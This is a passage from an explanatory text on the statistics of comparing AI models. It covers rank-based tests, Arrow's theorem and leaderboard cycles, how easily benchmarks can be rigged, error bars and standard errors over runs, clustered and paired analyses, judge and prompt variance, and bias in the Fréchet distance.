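A Friedman test over datasets, for one metric at a time, is much easier to interpret than a test that mixes metrics. Ten datasets can be treated as a sample of the many that a method might be used on, but distance, utility and privacy are not drawn at random from a population of metrics.

Benavoli, Corani and Mangili pointed out in 2016 that tests on mean ranks depend on the pool, just as the ranks do, so whether two methods differ "significantly" can depend on which other methods the researchers included.

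Suppose we compare models X and Y with eight others on 20 datasets. On ten datasets, X comes first and Y last. On the other ten, Y comes first and X second. X and Y have each beaten the other ten times, so a test based only on their wins and losses against each other would show no difference. But X has a mean rank of 1.5 and Y has 5.5, a gap of 4. The Nemenyi test, a common alternative to Conover's, requires a gap of about 3.03 for ten models and 20 datasets at the usual 5% level, so X would count as significantly better.

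As with generators A and B, one could reply that the eight models in between show that X's wins were large and its losses small. If so, the evaluator can measure those differences directly. Benavoli and colleagues recommend testing each pair on its own results, with either a sign test, which counts wins and losses, or a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which also accounts for the size of the differences. The evaluator then has to adjust for the number of pairs, because ten methods make 45 comparisons and some would look significant by chance.

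### Arrow's theorem

Pairwise majority avoids the dependence on other models but has another serious flaw. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from HELM's results on MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects. On formal logic, three older language models had the following results.

| Model | Accuracy (higher is better) | Time in seconds (lower is better) | Answer length in bytes (lower is better) |
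|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 1.17 |
| Qwen1.5 | 0.49 | 0.32 | 2.00 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 1.00 |

GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length. These majority results form a cycle, so no ranking can agree with all three. Mean ranks can't separate the models either, since each comes first, second and third once, for a mean of 2.00. Gordienko and colleagues searched groups of three metrics and found such cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects.

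The example also shows that ranks carry little information about the size of a difference. GPT-3.5 gets a full vote against GPT-4 for an answer that is a fraction of a byte shorter, the same as GPT-4 gets for 25 more correct answers out of every hundred.

A theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 implies that, with at least three models and at least two metrics, no method of turning the metrics' rankings into one overall ranking can meet all five conditions in the table below. Each rule in the right-hand column breaks one condition and meets the other four.

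| Condition | What it requires of a leaderboard | A rule that breaks only this condition |
|---|---|---|
| Universal domain | The rule works for every possible combination of rankings | Pairwise majority, used only where it produces no cycles |
| Social ordering | The result is a complete ranking without cycles (ties are allowed) | Pairwise majority, used everywhere |
| Weak Pareto | If every metric ranks X above Y, so does the leaderboard | Alphabetical order |
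| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | The order of X and Y depends only on how the metrics order X and Y | Mean rank |
| Non-dictatorship | No single metric always decides | Ranking on one metric alone |

The theorem guarantees that each rule fails for some combination of rankings, but not necessarily for the results of a given benchmark, so it doesn't imply that all leaderboards are arbitrary. For example, if one model dominates all the others, mean rank and pairwise majority both put it first, and adding a weak competitor can't change that.

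Arrow's theorem also covers only rules that use nothing but rankings. An arithmetic mean of scores scaled between fixed anchors uses the size of the differences as well. Each model's score depends only on its own results, so adding a model can never reverse the order of two others, which is why the arithmetic mean had no reversals in Rofin and colleagues' experiment. But the evaluator has to defend the anchors and the weights. The theorem is therefore a reason to think harder about scales, at least for metrics whose differences are meaningful, rather than to give up on combining metrics.

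### When the metrics agree enough

How often a rule fails depends on how much the metrics or tasks disagree. In 2024, Zhang and Hardt applied Arrow's theorem to multi-task benchmarks and found that the more diverse benchmarks were less stable. A benchmark is diverse if its tasks rank the models differently, and stable if irrelevant changes, such as adding a weak model, don't change its ranking.

If every task ranked the models identically, adding a new model could not reverse the order of two old ones, but the benchmark would provide no more information about the order than a single task. Generators A and B can change places only because attack success ranks the generators differently from the other two metrics, and that difference is the reason for measuring it.

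Gordienko and colleagues identified three patterns in the metrics' rankings, any one of which is enough for pairwise majority to produce a ranking without cycles.

- **Single-peaked rankings.** The models can stand in a line so that each metric has a favourite somewhere on the line and likes models less the further they are from it on either side. The line might run from small, fast models to large, accurate ones.
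- **Group-separable rankings.** Any set of three or more models splits into two groups such that each metric ranks one group entirely above the other, though not all metrics need to prefer the same group.
- **Nearly identical rankings.** Any two metrics disagree about the order of at most one pair of models.

The results for single-peaked and group-separable rankings also require an odd number of metrics, because an even number can split equally.

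Gordienko and colleagues then tested how common these patterns are in HELM's MMLU results. They used 83 sets of models and different selections from six metrics, four for accuracy and two for efficiency (time and answer length). The table shows the share of cases with each property when they used three metrics at a time.

| Metrics used | Single-peaked | Group-separable | Majority ranking without cycles |
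|---|---|---|---|
| Three accuracy metrics | 99.98% | 99.77% | 100.00% |
| Two accuracy, one efficiency | 82.39% | 88.33% | 99.94% |
| One accuracy, two efficiency | 39.79% | 53.61% | 80.84% |

The four accuracy metrics in the top row are easy to combine because they are almost the same metric. They all measure whether the model gave the right answer and differ only in how strictly they treat extra text and formatting, so the top row is less encouraging than it looks. In the middle row, the two accuracy metrics usually agree and outvote the efficiency metric, so the majority ranking is close to a ranking by accuracy.

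The bottom row most resembles a comparison of generators on distance, utility and privacy, and almost one in five of its cases has no consistent ranking. Three random rankings of three models form a cycle only 5.6% of the time, although the chance rises with the number of models and many of the 83 sets had more than three. Finding a consistent ranking in 81% of cases is therefore weak evidence of any helpful structure.

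Results were worse on OpenML, a collection of machine learning datasets, where only 4 of 80 datasets fitted one of the patterns, though 40 had a consistent majority ranking anyway. On another 21, a cycle or a tie made the full ranking inconsistent, but one model still beat every other.

For the remaining cases, Gordienko and colleagues recommend reporting a shortlist, which is the smallest group of models whose members all beat every model outside it. The user can then choose from the shortlist by whatever matters most, such as accuracy. The shortlist was shorter than the full list for 18 of the last 19 datasets. The procedure is sensible mainly because it avoids ranking models in an order the metrics don't support.

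Pairwise majority can produce a ranking that is consistent but still bad. The metrics' rankings of generators A, B and C are single-peaked in that order, so there is no cycle, and A wins. A would win even if every attack on it succeeded, because it would still lead on distance and utility, two of the three metrics. Under this rule, no amount of leakage can outweigh a small advantage on both of the other metrics. A hospital would be better off with almost any composite score that gave privacy a reasonable weight.

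### Which rules are hardest to cheat

Ranks also limit how much a developer can gain by cheating on a few tasks, an advantage that has little to do with scales. Under an arithmetic mean, a developer who secretly trains a model on a benchmark's questions can win through huge gains on a few tasks. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* calculates, for each model on a leaderboard, the smallest number of tasks its developer would have to train on to reach first place. It assumes that training on a task gives the model a perfect score on that task and changes nothing else.

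The calculation covers 22 models on the 57 subjects of MMLU, and 4,507 models on the 24 tasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning problems. The table gives the median over all models.

| Rule | MMLU, tasks needed out of 57 | BIG-Bench Hard, tasks needed out of 24 |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 16 (28%) | 13 (54%) |
| Median | 23 (40%) | 12 (50%) |
| Pairwise majority | 29 (51%) | 12 (50%) |
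| Mean win rate | 44.5 (78%) | 22 (92%) |

Under pairwise majority, a cheater has to train on about half the tasks, because a model that wins half of them can't lose a head-to-head comparison. Under the mean win rate, it has to train on more, because the leader already beats nearly everyone on nearly every task. Suppose the leader has a win rate of 0.95 and the cheater has 0.50 on every task. Training on a task raises the cheater's win rate there to 1, a gain of 0.50. To raise its average by 0.45, it has to train on 90% of the tasks, or 22 out of 24.

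These medians describe a typical model, which is far from first place, but the developers with the strongest reason to cheat are those whose models are already close to it. On BIG-Bench Hard, 0.98% of the models could reach first place by training on five tasks or fewer under the arithmetic mean, compared with 0.49% under the mean win rate and 0.33% under pairwise majority. For models near the top, pairwise majority was therefore slightly harder to cheat than the mean win rate, and the differences between the methods were much smaller than the medians suggest.

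On MMLU, the corresponding shares were 14% under the arithmetic mean and 5% under both the mean win rate and pairwise majority. With 22 models, that is three models and one model respectively, including the leader. Training on five subjects could therefore have moved either of two other models into first place under the arithmetic mean, but none under the other two rules.

*How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* also proves that finding the cheapest set of tasks to train on is NP-hard under the mean win rate, so no known method solves it quickly in every case. This difficulty gives little protection in practice, since standard software solved the problem exactly for both benchmarks.

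The analysis keeps the set of competitors fixed, which favours the mean win rate. A developer who can submit several models can raise its win rate without training on the test questions, by entering slightly worse versions of its own model and collecting the extra wins, as B would from D and E. Those extra entries would not raise the model's score under an arithmetic mean of raw scores or of scores scaled between fixed anchors.

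## Standard errors over runs: what is repeated and what the error bar means

The comparisons of generators A, B and C so far have treated averages over runs as exact. Another set of runs would have given slightly different averages, and perhaps a different winner. Researchers usually show this uncertainty with an error bar, but an error bar covers only what they varied between runs. If they trained one model and sampled from it five times, the bar doesn't measure how much the results would change if they trained the model again.

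### What can change between runs

*Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars*, a research review, lists several sources of variation, including the sampling of outputs, small differences between computers, randomness in the environments where AI agents work, and the evaluation procedure. For generative models, training and the choice of data also add variation. What an error bar measures depends on which of these sources vary between runs.

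| What changes between runs | What stays fixed | What the spread measures |
|---|---|---|
| Training seed (the number that starts the random number generator) | Training data and test items | How much the score changes if someone retrains the model |
| Sampled outputs | The trained model | How much the score changes if the same model generates a new batch |
| Test items | The trained model and its settings | How much the score depends on which questions the benchmark happens to contain |
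| Data split | The method and the full dataset | How much the score depends on which rows end up in the training set |
| Prompt | The model and the items | How much the score depends on the wording of the instructions |
| Judge | The outputs | How much the score depends on who or what grades them |

What to repeat depends on the claim. A hospital that has received one finished generator mainly needs to know how much the generator's output varies from batch to batch. A researcher who claims that a training method is better has to retrain, because a single training run may have gone unusually well. In that case, every batch from the model would be a little better than the method usually produces, and averaging more batches would only measure that one model more precisely.

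### Standard deviation, standard error and confidence interval

Suppose generator B's utility of 0.86 is the average of five training runs, which gave 0.84, 0.85, 0.86, 0.87 and 0.88. The standard deviation measures how much single runs differ:

$$s = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{r=1}^{n}(x_r-\bar x)^2} = \sqrt{\frac{0.0010}{4}} \approx 0.016.$$

The standard error estimates how much the average of five runs would vary if someone repeated the whole experiment:

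$$\mathrm{SE} = \frac{s}{\sqrt n} = \frac{0.016}{\sqrt 5} \approx 0.007.$$

More runs give a better estimate of the standard deviation but don't make it smaller. They do reduce the standard error, but halving it takes four times as many runs.

A 95% confidence interval is the average plus or minus a multiple of the standard error. The multiple comes from Student's t distribution, which accounts for $s$ being an estimate. For five runs it is 2.78, which gives 0.86 ± 0.020. For three runs it is 4.30, and it approaches 1.96 as the number of runs grows. If runs are independent and roughly normally distributed, an interval that uses 1.96 contains the true average only about 88% of the time with five runs and 81% with three.

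Somebody who plans to train generator B once and use the result needs a different range from these, because the next run can differ from the true average, which is itself uncertain. A 95% range for one new run is $\bar x \pm 2.78\, s\sqrt{1 + 1/5}$, or 0.86 ± 0.048.

A chart could therefore show the same five runs as 0.86 ± 0.016, 0.86 ± 0.007 or 0.86 ± 0.020, and all three would be correct. Without a label, a reader can't tell what the error bar represents. The smallest bar, one standard error, makes the result look the most certain. In *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, the computer scientist Ian Arawjo finds that AI developers who plot error bars nearly always use one standard error, often without a clear label. Scale AI gives its averages as plus or minus an unexplained number. The evaluation group METR was the only one Arawjo found that plotted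 95% intervals.

With a large sample, a bar of one standard error on each side contains the true value about 68% of the time, though readers tend to assume it almost always does. With five runs, this falls to about 63%, and with three runs to 58%. Arawjo suggests roughly doubling such bars before comparing models. That works for a benchmark with thousands of questions, but for three training runs the doubled bars are still much too narrow.

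Checking whether two error bars overlap is also an unreliable way to tell whether two models differ. If one-standard-error bars from independent sets of runs just touch, the difference has a p-value of about 0.16, meaning that equally good models would produce a gap at least that large about 16% of the time. If two 95% intervals just touch, the p-value is about 0.006. A gap between standard-error bars is therefore weak evidence of a difference, and 95% intervals can overlap slightly even when the difference is well established. Reporting a confidence interval for the difference itself avoids this problem.

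### How little three runs reveal

Papers on generative models often use three runs, which give a reasonable average but a very poor estimate of the spread. Pant, Newpane and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting Small Language Models to Romanized Nepali*, point out that with three runs, a 95% interval for the true standard deviation extends from 0.52 to 6.3 times the observed one. The same calculation gives 0.60 to 2.9 times for five runs and 0.69 to 1.8 times for ten. With five runs, then, generator B's true standard deviation could be anywhere from about 0.009 to 0.045.

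A method that looks more stable than another after three runs each may have had three similar runs by chance, so strong claims about stability need many more runs.

When retraining each model many times would take too much compute, researchers can pool the run-to-run variation from several models. Sengupta (2026), in *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?*, trained small language models with 16 combinations of five design changes, using two seeds for each combination and a few extra runs for one of them. Two runs are too few to estimate the spread of a single combination well. Pooling all the runs gave a standard deviation of 0.0036 in prediction loss, with as much information about the spread as 20 runs of one model. This assumes that the loss varies equally between runs for every combination, which two seeds per combination can't establish.

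Before the repeats, Sengupta had estimated the noise from the spread of the effects, assuming that most of the changes did nothing. That estimate was about six times too large because many of the changes did have an effect. Only three of the five changes stood out from the noise under that estimate, while a fourth also stood out under the pooled estimate.

Pant and colleagues also show how much an interval can depend on what is varied. They trained three small language models to answer in Nepali written with Latin letters, with three seeds per model, and tested them on 1,000 items. On chrF++, which scores overlap with a reference answer from 0 to 100, Llama-3.2-3B beat Gemma-2-2B by 1.50 points. Resampling the test items gave a 95% interval of 1.06 to 1.92 for this lead, while comparing the scores of the three seeds gave −0.10 to 3.09.

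These intervals are compatible. The models that Pant and colleagues trained would very probably keep their order on new test items, but the order is less certain if the models are retrained with new seeds. The seeds contribute a standard error of about 0.57 points to the difference and the items about 0.22, so more training runs would reduce the uncertainty, while a larger test set would barely change it.

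Leaving out failed runs makes the spread look smaller than it is. In one of this study's training runs, the validation loss jumped from 1.46 to 6.99 before it recovered. Pant and colleagues replaced the run under a rule they set after seeing its test scores, and they disclose this. The exclusion is acceptable for judging how well the method works when training succeeds, but anyone budgeting for training needs to know how often it fails.

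### More items or more outputs per item

Language models can answer the same question many times, which makes it cheap to repeat an evaluation without adding any questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, the paper that brought much of this statistics into language-model evaluation, shows how far such repeats help. Let $x_i$ be the average score a model would get on item $i$ over endless attempts, and let $\sigma_i^2$ be the variance of single attempts around that average. With $n$ independently chosen items and $k$ outputs for each, the variance of the final score is

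$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\mu) = \frac{1}{n}\left(\mathrm{Var}(x) + \frac{\mathrm{E}[\sigma_i^2]}{k}\right).$$

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, uses "data noise" for the part due to the choice of items and "prediction noise" for the part due to varying answers. Only the prediction noise is divided by $k$, so more outputs per item can shrink it to almost nothing, but the data noise stays at $\mathrm{Var}(x)/n$.

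In Miller's example, answers are either right or wrong, and the chance of a right answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across items. Then $\mathrm{Var}(x)$ is 1/12 and the average $\sigma_i^2$ is 1/6, which gives the following standard errors.

| Items | Outputs per item | Total outputs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 0.050 |
| 100 | 4 | 400 | 0.035 |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 0.029 |
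| 400 | 1 | 400 | 0.025 |

Ten thousand outputs on 100 items give a less precise score than 400 outputs on 400 items. The same logic applies when the items are datasets and the outputs are training runs. In Ketata and colleagues' comparison of table generators, a hundred runs per dataset instead of three would measure performance on the seven datasets more precisely, but would add very little information about performance on an eighth.

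The data noise disappears if the evaluator cares only about the items in the test. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, guidance from the US standards agency NIST, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) distinguish benchmark accuracy, which is performance on a fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. In the example, with 100 items and four outputs per item, the standard error is 0.020 for benchmark accuracy and 0.035 for generalized accuracy. A developer who has to fix 100 particular bugs needs the smaller standard error, but most people who cite a benchmark are making a claim about a skill, so they need the larger one.

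Making a model deterministic doesn't avoid the problem. Language models have a temperature setting, and at zero they always choose the most likely next word. In another of Miller's examples, a model answers true-or-false questions with a single word, and as before, its chance of being right is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. At temperature zero, it always gets a question right if that chance was above one half, and always gets it wrong otherwise. Repeated runs then agree perfectly, so an error bar based on them would have zero width. But $\mathrm{Var}(x)$ triples from 1/12 to 1/4, and the standard error on 100 questions is 0.050, the same as with one random answer per question.

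### Items that come in groups

The formulas above assume that items are independent, which often isn't true. Reading tests ask several questions about one passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage may get all of them wrong. Suppose a test has ten passages with ten questions each, and a model gets the questions on each passage either all right or all wrong. The test then contains ten independent observations, not 100. At an accuracy of 50%, the standard error is about 0.16 instead of 0.05.

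Real cases lie somewhere between this extreme and full independence. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, a method from the social sciences that measures how similar the scores within each group are:

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{clustered}} = \sqrt{\mathrm{SE}^2 + \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_c\sum_i\sum_{j\ne i}(s_{i,c}-\bar s)(s_{j,c}-\bar s)}.$$

Here $s_{i,c}$ is the score on item $i$ in group $c$, and $\bar s$ is the overall average. If the model tends to do well or badly on a whole group, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows.

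With Anthropic models, Miller found that clustering made a large difference on some tests and almost none on others.

| Test | How the questions are grouped | Ordinary standard error | Clustered standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | By passage of text | 0.44 | 1.34 |
| MGSM | Same question in several languages | 0.86 | 1.62 |
| RACE-H | By passage of text | 0.46 | 0.51 |

On DROP, 9,622 questions gave about as much information as 1,000 independent ones would have. Someone who ignored the fact that questions share passages could easily treat a two-point lead as well established when it wasn't.

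Chandrahas (2026) points out in *evalci*, a software library for comparing language models, that several answers to one question also form a group. Treating 100 questions with ten answers each as 1,000 independent observations makes the standard error too small. The simplest remedy is to average the answers to each question, then calculate the standard error from the 100 averages. The five folds that Landsgesell and colleagues average are not independent either, because any two training sets in five-fold cross-validation share three quarters of their rows.

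### Comparing two models on the same items

If two models take the same test, a hard item tends to lower both scores, so part of the noise cancels in the difference between them. The variance of the difference is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\mu_A-\hat\mu_B) = \mathrm{Var}(\hat\mu_A)+\mathrm{Var}(\hat\mu_B)-2\,\mathrm{Cov}(\hat\mu_A,\hat\mu_B).$$

A paired analysis makes use of this by calculating the difference on each item and then the standard error of those differences. If both models' scores have the same variance and a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance of the difference. (Miller's paper gives a reduction of one third for this case, but its own variances and covariance imply one half.)

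The method also works for training runs if they share something, such as training data. Suppose generator B was trained five times, each time on a fresh sample of real rows, and a modified version of B was trained on the same five samples.

| Run | B | Modified B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.01 |
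| 5 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.02 |

The modified version is better by 0.014 on average. If we ignore the pairing, the 95% interval for its lead is 0.014 ± 0.025, which includes zero. The paired interval is only 0.014 ± 0.007, because most of the variation came from the samples of rows and both versions were trained on the same samples. Sharing a seed number does not by itself make two runs a pair, since the same seed may produce unrelated starting weights in models with different architectures. In Sengupta's experiment, runs with the same seed did at least use the same training data in the same order.

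A paired test requires each model's result on every question, which developers often don't publish. Chandrahas reanalysed the results of nine models on the 14,042 questions of MMLU but had only their overall accuracies, so the tests had to be unpaired. After correction for all 36 possible comparisons, the 0.8-point difference between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o was not significant. If the two models' answers had a correlation of 0.5, a paired test would have reduced the standard error of the difference from about 0.37 points to 0.26, probably enough to make the difference significant.

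Pairing also makes repeated outputs more useful. Data noise is often the larger source of error in a single model's score, so adding items helps most. But similar models do poorly on the same items, so pairing removes much of the data noise from the difference between their scores. Repeated outputs reduce prediction noise, which pairing doesn't remove because each model's random answers are independent of the other's.

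Wang measured both kinds of noise for all pairs of models on many benchmarks. With 1,000 answers to each of the 500 mathematics problems in MATH500, the paired data noise was typically less than half the prediction noise. The table gives Wang's approximate figures for a model with 50% accuracy on HumanEval, a programming test with 164 questions.

| Analysis | Smallest significant difference at the 5% level |
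|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer per question | 12 points |
| Unpaired, averaged over many answers | 8 points |
| Paired, one answer per question | 8 points |
| Paired, averaged over many answers | 2–4 points |

Repeated outputs can therefore make a comparison of two similar models much more precise, even though they add little precision to either model's score. The gain is largest for models that are nearly the same. Wang compared two training runs that started from the same checkpoint (a saved state of a model) on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The paired difference was 1.7 standard errors from zero, and 3.5 after averaging over five consecutive checkpoints. The paired data noise was only about a sixth of the prediction noise.

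This result helps in reading training curves, which plot a model's score on one benchmark as training goes on. A curve jumps up and down because of prediction noise, but it doesn't show data noise because the questions never change. Two clearly separated curves are good evidence that one run is better only if data noise is small, as it was here. Data noise may not be small when the two models are very different.

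Wang also found a rule of thumb for tests with right and wrong answers. With one answer per question, the paired standard error of the difference between two models is usually close to $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, the ordinary standard error for one model with accuracy $p$ on $n$ questions. With 500 questions and an accuracy of 70%, that is about two points, so a lead of less than four points isn't convincing without a more careful analysis. The rule is based on observations of current benchmarks and language models, and may not hold for generators of tables or images.

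### Intervals for small benchmarks

Miller calculates intervals as the average plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. This relies on the central limit theorem, which states that averages of many independent values are approximately normally distributed. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that many modern benchmarks are too small for this approximation. Expert-written tests are expensive, and benchmarks have become harder but not larger. For example, MLE-bench has 75 machine learning competitions, and the mathematics contest AIME has only 15 problems.

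The problem is clearest when a model answers all 20 questions on a test correctly. Its estimated variance is zero, so the interval runs from 100% to 100%, even though the model could still fail on other questions. With 18 correct answers, the interval is 77% to 103%.

A better alternative is the Wilson interval, which dates from 1927. For an observed accuracy $\hat p$ on $n$ questions, with $z = 1.96$ for 95%, it is

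$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}} \;\pm\; \frac{z}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}.$$

This gives 84% to 100% for 20 correct answers and 70% to 97% for 18. The range never goes above 100%, and it still has a sensible width when every answer is right.

Bowyer and colleagues tested several kinds of interval on simulated benchmarks. They drew 100 true accuracies uniformly between 0 and 1, simulated 200 sets of results for each accuracy at sizes of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions, and counted how often each interval contained the true accuracy. Even with 100 questions, nominal 95% normal-theory intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time, and they did worse with fewer questions. Bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the observed results, also fell short of 95%. Wilson intervals and Bayesian intervals, which combine the results with a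 prior assumption about which accuracies are plausible, both did well.

The Bayesian intervals do well in this test partly because they assume that all accuracies are equally likely, which is exactly how Bowyer and colleagues generated the data. This guarantees the right coverage on average. In further simulations with other distributions of accuracy, the Bayesian intervals were usually no worse than normal-theory intervals and often better. The 92.5% is also an average that includes accuracies near 0 and 1, where normal theory works worst. For a model that gets about half of 100 questions right, the normal-theory interval is fine.

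The stronger argument for changing methods is that Wilson intervals take one line of code and are never much worse. But they also assume that questions are independent. When Bowyer and colleagues simulated questions in groups, only a Bayesian model that included the groups had the right coverage on small tests. The Wilson interval and Miller's clustered standard error did not. A clustered standard error needs a fair number of groups because it estimates the variation between groups from the groups themselves.

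Privacy tests of synthetic data have the same problem. If an attack fails on all 20 of the unusual records that an evaluator tries, the Wilson interval for its success rate still reaches 16%.

### Error from prompts and judges

Adding items reduces data noise, but not the error from a choice that applies to every item. If one lenient judge grades 10,000 answers, the average score will still be too high.

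Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, extends the variance formula to such choices. With $N$ items, $V$ wordings of the prompt, $M$ judges and $R$ repeats, the main terms are

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta) \approx \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{item}}}{N}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{prompt}}}{V}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{judge}}}{M}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{item×judge}}}{NM}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{prompt×judge}}}{VM}+\dots+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{repeat}}}{NVMR}.$$

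The term for items and judges together covers disagreements about particular items, as when one judge is stricter than another only about medical questions. Suppose the standard deviation is 0.40 between items and 0.03 between judges, and ignore the other terms. With 100 items and one judge, the standard error is 0.050. An evaluator who left out the variation between judges would report 0.040, which is fairly close. With 10,000 items and one judge, the standard error is 0.030, but the same evaluator would report 0.004.

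The ordinary interval can therefore become less reliable as the data grow. Messing demonstrated this with 4,676 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose between two models' answers. Three language models judged each comparison with five different prompts, and the target was the average over all these judges and prompts. With one judge and one prompt, ordinary 95% intervals had reasonable coverage for 100 comparisons, but for 2,000 they contained the target only 78% of the time. Intervals that included the variation between judges and prompts kept their coverage at or above 95%. The experiment shows how far the result from one judge and prompt can be from the average, but it didn't test whether that average was right.

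The main source of error varies a lot between tasks. The next table gives the largest contributions to the variance of the average for two of Messing's examples, AILuminate and MMLU. AILuminate is a safety benchmark on which AI judges decide whether answers are acceptable, while MMLU has an answer key and needs no judge.

| Source of variation | AILuminate (141 items, 3 judges) | MMLU (200 items, 3 models tested) |
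|---|---|---|
| Items | 20.8% (within categories) | 79.9% (within and between categories) |
| Judges | 43.8% | – |
| Items and judges together | 16.7% | – |
| Prompts and judges together | 12.4% | – |
| Items and tested models together | – | 10.5% |

On AILuminate, Messing projects that using three judges and three prompts would cut the standard error by 49% compared with one of each, at nine times the cost. Adding two more prompts and eight repeats would cut it by only another 5%, at 120 times the original cost. On MMLU, the budget would be better spent on more items.

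These percentages depend on which prompts the evaluator considers equivalent. The combined share of all prompt terms on MMLU was only 2.7%, but Messing had excluded a fifth prompt that did not ask for a letter as the answer, so many responses ran too long and were cut off. Counting those responses as wrong would have raised the share to 70%. The exclusion is reasonable, since that prompt tested something other than knowledge. But repeated runs would not have revealed the problem to an evaluator who had used only that prompt.

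Some published error bars leave out even the variation due to the choice of items. The leaderboard of Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests AI agents on 89 computer tasks, calculates its intervals from repeated trials of those tasks. Messing reanalysed 16 pairs of neighbouring models and found that these intervals did not overlap for 4 of them. The agents' scores also depend on the harness, the software that gives a model its instructions and tools. When Messing included tasks and harnesses as sources of variation, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs. A company that always uses one harness can leave out the variance between harnesses, but it then needs results from its own harness. For everyone else, an interval from repeated trials is a lower bound on the uncertainty.

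Developers can also exploit the noise by testing many versions of a model and publishing only the best result. For generator B, the best of five runs is 0.88, but the average is 0.86. Meta reportedly tested 27 private Llama 4 variants in Chatbot Arena, and Messing estimated how many rating points a developer would gain there by entering that many equally good versions and publishing only the best. With about 3,500 votes per model, the gain is 10 points under human voting but 41 if one AI judge with one prompt replaces the voters. Averaging over three judges and five prompts reduces the 41 points to 7. More votes reduce the noise from voters and matches, but not the error of a single judge.

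### Bias in the Fréchet distance

All of the variation so far is noise, which makes results scatter around some average. Bias is the gap between that average and the true value, and repeating a run doesn't reduce it. A judge's leniency is noise if the evaluator picks new judges at random for each repeat, but bias if the same judge grades every time.

The Fréchet distance between real and generated data is biased even when calculated correctly. Its formula uses means and covariances, which evaluators estimate from a limited number of samples, and errors in those estimates count as differences between the two sets. Suppose the real data have a single feature with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a perfect generator matches both. In a sample of $n$ outputs, the squared error averages about $1/n$ for the mean and $1/(2n)$ for the standard deviation. Squared errors cannot cancel, so the perfect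 generator gets an average distance of about $1.5/n$ instead of 0.

The bias is negligible with one feature, but the image network Inception-v3 produces 2,048 features, whose covariance matrix has more than two million distinct entries. In *Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) prove that for normally distributed features the bias can grow as fast as $d^2/n$, where $d$ is the number of features and $n$ is the number of samples. When there are more samples than features, the standard deviation between repeats grows only about as fast as $\sqrt{d/n}$, so repeated estimates of the distance can agree closely and all be far too high.

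In one experiment, Chen and colleagues generated artificial data with 5,000 features and a true distance of 5. With 100,000 samples, the usual formula gave an average of 37.86 over 50 repeats, with a standard deviation of only 0.014. A 95% confidence interval from those repeats would be 37.86 ± 0.004, which is almost 33 units above the true value.

The bias differs between models, as Chong and Forsyth (2019) showed in *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them*, so it can change their order as well as raise their distances, even when every model is scored on the same number of images. Suppose model X has a true distance of 5.0 and a bias of $30{,}000/n$, while model Y has a true distance of 5.4 and a bias of $20{,}000/n$. With 10,000 images each, X scores 8.0 and Y scores 7.4, so Y ranks first even though its true distance is larger. With 50,000 images each, X scores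 5.6 and Y scores 5.8, which is the correct order.

Newer evidence suggests that the usual formula can be reliable for comparing models on large samples of equal size, though Chong and Forsyth concluded that all comparisons with it are unreliable. Chen and colleagues tested seven image generators, using a bias-corrected distance from 300,000 images as the reference. With 50,000 images the usual formula was off by 0.63 on average, but this error had a standard deviation of only 0.03 across the generators, so most of it would cancel when comparing two of them. With 10,000 images the average error was 3.59 and its standard deviation was 0.13, so models with close scores could easily swap ranks. Comparing one model's distance from 10,000 images with another's published distance from 50,000 would be much worse, because the bias alone differs by about three points.

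Chong and Forsyth correct the bias by calculating the distance at several sample sizes and extrapolating to an infinite sample. If the bias is $a/n$, two sizes are enough. Model X scores 8.0 with 10,000 images and 6.5 with 20,000, so $2 \times 6.5 - 8.0$ gives the true distance, 5.0. Chen and colleagues extended this to more complicated forms of bias and developed a different correction, RTD, which estimates the error terms directly from separate batches. The table shows the average errors of these methods for the seven generators.

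| Images | Usual formula | Simple extrapolation | Second-order extrapolation | RTD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3.59 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 101.59 |
| 20,000 | 1.72 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.49 |
| 50,000 | 0.63 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.08 |

RTD is the most accurate method with 50,000 images but useless with 10,000. Simple extrapolation can fail too. In the artificial experiment with 5,000 features, it gave a distance of −9.13, which is clearly wrong because a distance can't be negative. Here too, repeating the calculation would not have revealed the error, because the standard deviation between repeats was only 0.03.

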